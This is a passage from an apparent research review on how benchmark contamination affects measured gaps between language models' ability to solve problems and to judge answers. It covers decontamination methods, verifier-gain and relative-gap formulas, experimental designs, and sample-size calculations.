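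The study also found that altering a question can accidentally make its answer key wrong. TruthfulQA includes a question about the age at which you can vote, and the official answer is that it depends on the country. One rewrite specified the United States but kept the old answer. In a judging test that used the old labels, a judge would lose a point for accepting "18". Someone therefore has to check the labels again even when a question is only reworded.

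None of these experiments tested judging, but both measures would work for it if verdicts, rather than answers, were marked correct or incorrect.

### When a restored average hides uncorrected items

Another approach keeps the questions and changes how the contaminated model produces its answers. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, tested four such methods, which try to suppress memorised responses so that the model performs as it would have without the leak. Researchers usually consider a method successful if the treated model's average score equals the clean model's.

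Hou and colleagues point out that errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Suppose a clean model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 80%, and the treated model solves each in 50%. Both models average 50%, but the treated model's rate on each problem is 30 percentage points away from the clean model's.

They trained three small open models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, mixed with other data. They then drew 50 answers to every question from each model and compared the success rates question by question. They averaged the absolute differences within groups of questions on which the clean model had similar success rates, then averaged across the groups. Without this grouping, a method that made the model fail every question would score well when the clean model is weak, because the clean model also fails most of them.

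These are the results for Llama 2 7B, in percentage points. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Difference between averages | Grouped difference per question |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| TED | 28.1 | 32.5 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| LNE-blocking | 2.4 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | 7.3 | 19.1 |

Question by question, LNE-blocking is barely better than no treatment, though it looks almost perfect by the usual measure. The scores it left too high added 10.4 points to the average over all questions, and the scores it pushed too low subtracted 8.4 points, so the errors nearly cancelled. RailCap did best by the new measure, but it still left a difference of 19 points, and Hou and colleagues devised both RailCap and the measure.

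This matters for studies of whether a model can judge answers to problems it can't solve, because researchers must first identify those problems. After LNE-blocking, some problems that the clean model could solve would count as unsolved. If the model then judged answers to them well, it would seem able to judge answers to problems it couldn't solve, but only because LNE-blocking had damaged its ability to solve them.

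RailCap would also affect solving and judging unequally. When the last four tokens of a response match the model's own most probable response, RailCap makes the next token of that most probable response less likely. A one-word verdict is too short to trigger this, so RailCap, like a high temperature, could widen the measured gap.

Hou and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the leaked questions and tested them on the originals. Without treatment, the grouped differences were 70% to 89% as large as after training on the exact questions. Some of these differences come from the extra training itself, because the measure includes questions that hadn't leaked. But together with Sun and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that rewording alone removes little of the contamination.

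### Problems generated by program

A program can produce so many problems that a model is unlikely to have seen any particular one. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks, ranging from arithmetic on lists of numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. Solving programs check that each problem has a solution, and if there are several, the benchmark accepts any of them.

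Srivastava and colleagues state that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. If a training set contained 10¹² of them, a new random instance would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them. But for two tasks, placing queens on a chessboard and satisfying logical formulas, they give a lower figure, more than 10¹². A training set with 10¹² instances of either task could include nearly all the possible ones, so the same calculation would give no useful limit. However, no real training set is likely to contain nearly that many instances of one puzzle.

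Counting instances also overstates how different the problems are. Renaming the pegs in an 8-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle produces a new instance, but the shortest solution from the standard starting position is the same list of 255 moves with different peg names. A model that had memorised the list for one set of names could solve the others by substituting the new names.

Program-generated problems are therefore the least likely of the four types to have appeared verbatim in training data, but a model may still have learned procedures for solving them. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, saying that their protection covers only the memorisation of exact instances and that learning a general strategy is genuine learning. That position is reasonable for a benchmark that measures whether a model can solve these puzzles. It is less satisfactory for comparing solving with judging, because a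 model may have had far more training in one than the other. The generators are public, so a developer could train a model on millions of solved Sudoku grids without including any test instance. If the effect resembled that in DeepSeek-Math, the model would become much better at solving but hardly any better at judging.

BeyondBench tests how well models solve problems, but its checking programs could also label candidate answers for a test of judging. A program that can confirm any valid answer can label answers from any model, including unusual but correct ones. Researchers could then generate the problems, answers and labels after training had ended, so none of these could have appeared in the training data. To control for learned procedures, they would also need to know how much training the model had in both solving and checking such puzzles.

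## Which published gaps could contamination explain, and how should one be measured?

Four studies of how well models generate and judge answers rely mainly on public benchmarks, and their main texts report no test for contamination.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and found that models gained little from checking their own answers and more when a model from another family checked them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept right answers more reliably on easy problems and miss more errors when a strong model wrote the answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gain more from checking their own answers, relative to the room they have left to improve. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often matched or beat people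 at writing answers but were worse at picking the right answer from a list.

| Study | Gap measure | Problems | Candidates | Likely effect of leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Accuracy of accepted answers minus accuracy of all answers | Six public sets, one with problems from 1983 onwards, and three generated sets | New answers from the tested models | Smaller gains from self-checking, possibly larger gains from checking other models |
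| Zhou and colleagues | The same, plus balanced accuracy | Twelve public sets, 2020–2025 | New answers from the tested models | Smaller gains, and a stronger link between easy problems and acceptance |
| Song and colleagues | The same, also as a share of the room left | GSM8K and MATH (2021), Natural Questions (2019), small Sudokus | New answers from the tested models | A smaller plain gap, possibly a larger relative one |
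| *The Generative AI Paradox* | Writing and choosing, each compared with people | Thirteen public language datasets, 2017–2022 | Published ones where available | Fewer errors in choosing |

### Less room to improve on memorised problems

The first three studies use the judge as a filter. A model writes many answers, a judge discards the ones it considers wrong, and the researchers compare accuracy before and after. Lu and colleagues call the difference verifier gain:

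verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the solver's accuracy is G, and the judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then:

precision = G × a / [G × a + (1 − G) × b]

At the clean rates in the earlier worked example, the solver is right 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Precision is 75%, so the verifier gain is 25 points, the same as the raw generation–judging gap. But the gain falls quickly as the solver improves.

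| Solver accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Precision | Verifier gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 50 |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | 92.3% | 12.3 | 20 |
| 95% | 75% | 75% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 4.9 | 5 |

The gain cannot exceed 100% minus the solver's accuracy. The judge is much better in the last row than in the first, but its gain is only a fifth as large. Judging can therefore seem almost useless on a benchmark the model has memorised, even when contamination has improved the judge.

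Song and colleagues point out this ceiling, noting that a model with 99% accuracy has at most one point left to gain. They therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left on it. This introduces a different distortion. For a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, the relative gain on a problem works out as:

relative gain = 1 − b / (share of all answers accepted)

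As the solver improves, the judge accepts more answers, so the relative gain rises even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the table, the relative gain is 50% in the first row and 66% in the third, with the same judge. A leak that raises only the generation score would lower the plain gap and raise the relative one.

Song and colleagues' main result, that the gap grows with pretraining compute, holds for the relative gap but not for the plain one. On GSM8K, when models explained each verdict and then answered right or wrong, the relative gap was 4.5% for Qwen-2 1.5B and 20.2% for Qwen-2 72B. The larger model also solved far more problems (82% against 49%). If all the problems were equally hard and the larger model judged no better than the smaller one, its relative gap would be about 7% under the relative-gap formula. So better solving accounts for only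 a small part of the increase. The larger model must also have been better at judging, either through skill or because it remembered more answers.

Their Sudoku results suggest skill rather than contamination. They gave models 288 puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid, and leaked benchmark answers are unlikely to explain the results. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8% and did almost nothing for the smaller Qwen-2 models. Llama 3 70B gained nothing, so large models do not always benefit.

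Contamination can also inflate verifier gain, because Lu and colleagues calculate precision over all problems together. In the earlier heavy-exposure case, the solver's overall accuracy is 63.5%. The familiarity judge, which accepts every answer to an exposed problem and rejects all others, has a precision of 95%, so the verifier gain is 31.5 points. But using this judge as a filter wouldn't improve the solver's accuracy, because it would accept the first answer to each exposed problem and reject every attempt at the others.

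Lu and colleagues ran this kind of filtering with 144 solver–judge pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem and keeping the last one if the judge accepted none. Averaged over the tasks, verifier gain predicted the real improvement well, so their judges probably did not rely heavily on familiarity. The same comparison could check single benchmarks for contamination. A predicted gain far above the real one would suggest that the judge is recognising problems instead of checking answers. The other two studies calculate the gain within each problem first, which avoids this error.

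### Findings that a leak could imitate

Uneven contamination could produce Lu and colleagues' main finding. Suppose one model has memorised a benchmark and solves 95% of it, while a model from another family solves 50%. If the first model correctly judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, its verifier gain is 4.4 points on its own answers and 40 points on the other model's. Someone who didn't know about the contamination might conclude that models are bad at checking themselves and good at checking others.

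However, contamination does not easily explain two of their results. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but a judge that remembered the right answer should reject them. Self-checking also brought little gain on any of the nine tasks, including the three with newly generated problems.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything, but the difference is large.

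Zhou and colleagues' finding about easy problems is more vulnerable to contamination. They define a problem's difficulty by how often their 15 models solve it. If a problem leaked into the training data of several models, those models solve it more often, so it counts as easy. The same models then judge answers to it, and may accept right answers because they remember them. A leak could therefore make a problem look easy and its right answers more likely to be accepted, even if the problem is hard for a model that has never seen it.

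Some of the link probably comes from how these judges work. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. This mechanism could plausibly produce the link without contamination, but contamination could also act through it, because a judge could recite a memorised solution instead of working one out.

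A judge that only solves the problem again and compares answers will accept a right candidate whenever its own answer is right, which happens with probability G. If it never makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate, it rejects every wrong one, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + G)/2. A leak that raised G from 50% to 95% would raise balanced accuracy from 75% to 97.5%, shrinking the raw gap from 25 points to 2.5. When balanced accuracy is rescaled so that chance is zero, it equals G, so the rescaled gap is zero with or without a leak. A positive rescaled gap would therefore suggest that the judge does something more, such as checking steps or recognising answers that it can't produce.

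Memorised answers are unlikely to explain Zhou and colleagues' finding about strong models' errors. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. The researchers labelled each solution by its final answer, so a judge that had memorised the answers would have rejected nearly all the wrong solutions, whichever model wrote them. Errors in the answer keys could contribute to the gap, because a strong model's right answer would then count as wrong and the judge would be correct to accept it.

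These measures can also fail to detect a leak. Song and colleagues found gaps close to zero on Natural Questions and concluded that filtering doesn't help with factual recall, while Davidson and colleagues found that models could judge facts they couldn't yet produce. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues' judges saw only answers that the model had written itself. If a model recognises a leaked answer but never writes it, filtering can't select it. A judging test that includes the right answer as a candidate would reveal the leak.

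*The Generative AI Paradox* is the only one of the four to discuss how contamination would affect both tests. It argues that a leak "should have similar effects" on writing and choosing, which seems doubtful here. People graded the written answers and could accept any adequate one, so a model had little need to remember the published answer, but to choose correctly it had to pick that exact answer. A leak would probably have helped more with choosing, and made the reported weakness in choosing look smaller than it was.

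One result suggests that memory didn't help GPT-4 much. The model had to choose between published summaries of news articles from the XSUM dataset and wrong summaries. It chose correctly every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A model that recognised the published summary should have chosen it in both cases.

In a second experiment, the models answered questions about text they had just written. The paper describes this test as safe from contamination because the text was new. For XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote an article from a published summary and then had to pick the summary that fitted it. The article was new, but the summaries they chose from were the same as before, so a model could still have recognised the right one. The models still made frequent errors, and contamination would only have reduced the number.

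### Public and generated tasks

The nine tasks that Lu and colleagues used look like a natural test for contamination, since six are public and three are not. They generated 1,000 problems for each of the three:

- In Sudoku, the model fills in 12 missing cells of a 9 × 9 grid.
- In 3SAT, it finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula with two to eight variables.
- In matrix multiplication, it multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of whole numbers between −5 and 5. There are about 2 × 10³³ such pairs, so no model can have memorised more than a tiny fraction of the products.

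Gains were high on the public benchmarks GSM8K and AIME and on two generated tasks, Sudoku and 3SAT. They were lower on matrix multiplication, which is also generated, and on the public tests of science, social science and common sense. If leaks determined the gains, one would expect the public tasks to differ from the generated ones.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of checking each task needs. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, which is easier than solving it. Checking a matrix product mostly means multiplying again, and checking a fact requires knowing it. This explanation fits the results well but doesn't rule out contamination. Gains on GSM8K and AIME could be high partly because the judges have memorized the answers, while gains on Sudoku are high because it is easy to check.

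The tasks also differ in how much guessing helps. Random values satisfy a typical 3SAT clause seven times out of eight, and these formulas have only two to eight clauses, so guessing solves roughly half of them. Guessing almost never produces the right matrix product, so the solver accuracies start from very different levels.

To separate contamination from task type, researchers would need public and unseen versions of the same task, such as GSM8K problems and newly generated word problems of the same kind. AIME might allow a comparison by date, since Lu and colleagues used 963 problems from 1983 to 2025. But the contest adds only 30 problems a year, so few would be unseen. Lu and colleagues remark that AIME stood out from the other tasks, possibly because some models' late training data included similar problems.

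### Crossing exposure with candidates

A cleaner experiment would have the same model solve and judge two sets of problems, one that appeared in its training data and one that didn't. For each set, the model would judge two batches of candidate solutions. The first batch for the exposed problems would be the published one, which may also have leaked. Clean problems can't have leaked candidates, so researchers would make their first batch by the same method as the published one and keep it private. The second batch would be newly made for both sets.

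The estimate is the difference between the two gaps, where J is judging accuracy and G is the generation score:

difference in differences = (J exposed − G exposed) − (J clean − G clean)

With hypothetical scores, the results might look like this:

| Problems | Generation score | Judging, first batch | Judging, fresh batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Exposed | 80% | 95% | 85% |

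With fresh candidates, the gap is 25 points on the clean problems and 5 on the exposed ones, so the estimate is −20 points. With the first batch, it is −10. The 10-point difference between the two estimates measures the extra help from having seen the candidates or their labels. If all the candidates had been published, this help would have made the shrinkage look half as large.

The estimate also depends on the scale. If researchers rescale judging accuracy so that chance is zero, the estimate is −10 points with fresh candidates and +10 with the first batch. They should report the estimates with and without rescaling, or choose one scale before seeing the results.

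Each problem should have equal numbers of right and wrong candidate solutions, all written by models other than the one being tested. Some of the wrong solutions should reach the right final answer through bad reasoning.

The solver and the judge should be the same model with the same training. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of their solvers as judges, using graded solutions to MATH's training problems, and tested them on MATH's test problems. This was legitimate training and suited their question of how best to allocate computing power, but a gap between such a judge and the original solver would partly reflect the judge's extra training.

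The comparison assumes that the exposed and clean problems would have had the same gap without a leak. This is hard to ensure, whether the clean problems are post-cutoff, held-out or perturbed.

### How many problems are enough?

The estimate combines four scores, so their random errors add up. A score with an expected value p, measured on n independent problems, has a variance of p × (1 − p)/n. With rates of 50% and 75% in both groups, the standard error of the estimate is:

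√[2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25) / n] = √(0.875 / n)

With 500 problems in each group, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the 20-point shrinkage in the example. With 30 problems, the number in one year of AIME, the standard error is about 17 points and the interval extends 33 points either way, so even a very large effect could go undetected.

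| Problems per group | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.1 points | ±33 |
| 64 | 11.7 points | ±23 |
| 128 | 8.3 points | ±16 |
| 500 | 4.2 points | ±8 |
| 2,700 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 |

The rows for 64 and 128 problems match the sizes of the GPQA and MATH samples that Singhi and colleagues used, which are not unusual for experiments that need many answers per problem. An experiment would need about 2,700 problems per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. Rescaling the judging accuracy doubles its random error and so raises the standard error with 500 problems from 4.2 to 6.3 points.

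These figures assume that all the scores are independent, but in this design the model solves and judges the same problems. If it tends to judge well on the problems it can solve, the two scores are positively correlated, and part of the random error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two results on each problem, the standard error for 500 problems falls from 4.2 to 3.0 points. A negative correlation would increase the standard error.

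Eight answers or verdicts on one problem carry less information than eight on different problems. For example, a judge that misunderstands the problem may get all eight verdicts wrong. The usual correction divides the total number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number per problem and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same problem.

Suppose researchers collect eight generated answers and eight verdicts for each of 500 problems, and the correlation between results on the same problem is 0.5 for answers and 0.3 for verdicts. Treating all 4,000 results on each test as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points. The correct figure is 2.9, ignoring the correlation between solving and judging. Unlimited sampling from the same problems would lower it only to 2.7, so adding problems helps more than adding answers or verdicts per problem.

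The simplest way to handle both complications is to calculate a gap for each problem, defined as the share of right verdicts minus the share of right answers, and base the standard error on how much these gaps vary between problems. Researchers should treat problems that are versions of the same original as a single unit.

### Contaminating a model on purpose

The strongest test is to leak problems deliberately. Researchers could write new problems and add a random half of them to the training data of an open model. The two halves would be equally hard on average, for both solving and judging, which removes the main weakness of comparing old problems with new ones, that they may differ in difficulty. Some problems could be leaked with answers, others with worked solutions or labelled candidates.

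A better version would train two copies of the model, each on a different half of the problems. Every problem would then be exposed for one copy and clean for the other, so researchers could compare results on the same problem with and without exposure. With 1,000 problems, the standard error would be about 3 points, or about 2 if the gaps on the same problem had a correlation of 0.5 between copies. A third copy, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would show how much the leak also changed performance on problems that hadn't leaked.

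Davidson and colleagues have done much of this with their invented facts. They asked related questions with different answers, such as what cures a real disease, to check that training hadn't simply damaged the model. They released their code, so other researchers could adapt it to benchmark problems.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps, which depend on what a model remembers, from computational gaps, which arise because some solutions are easier to check than to find. They chose to study facts partly because it is difficult to trace reasoning ability to particular training documents. A leaked mathematics problem involves both kinds of gap, since the model can remember the answer or work it out. An experiment with such problems would therefore need ones that the model can sometimes solve without a leak, and candidate solutions whose reasoning it has to check.

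Part of the test may need no new training, because researchers could ask the existing Hubble models, trained with and without copies of test items, to judge candidate answers to those items. However, many of the items are short questions, so they would provide little evidence about judging worked solutions. A leak during pretraining is also more realistic than one added by fine-tuning, because the model can forget it during the rest of its training.
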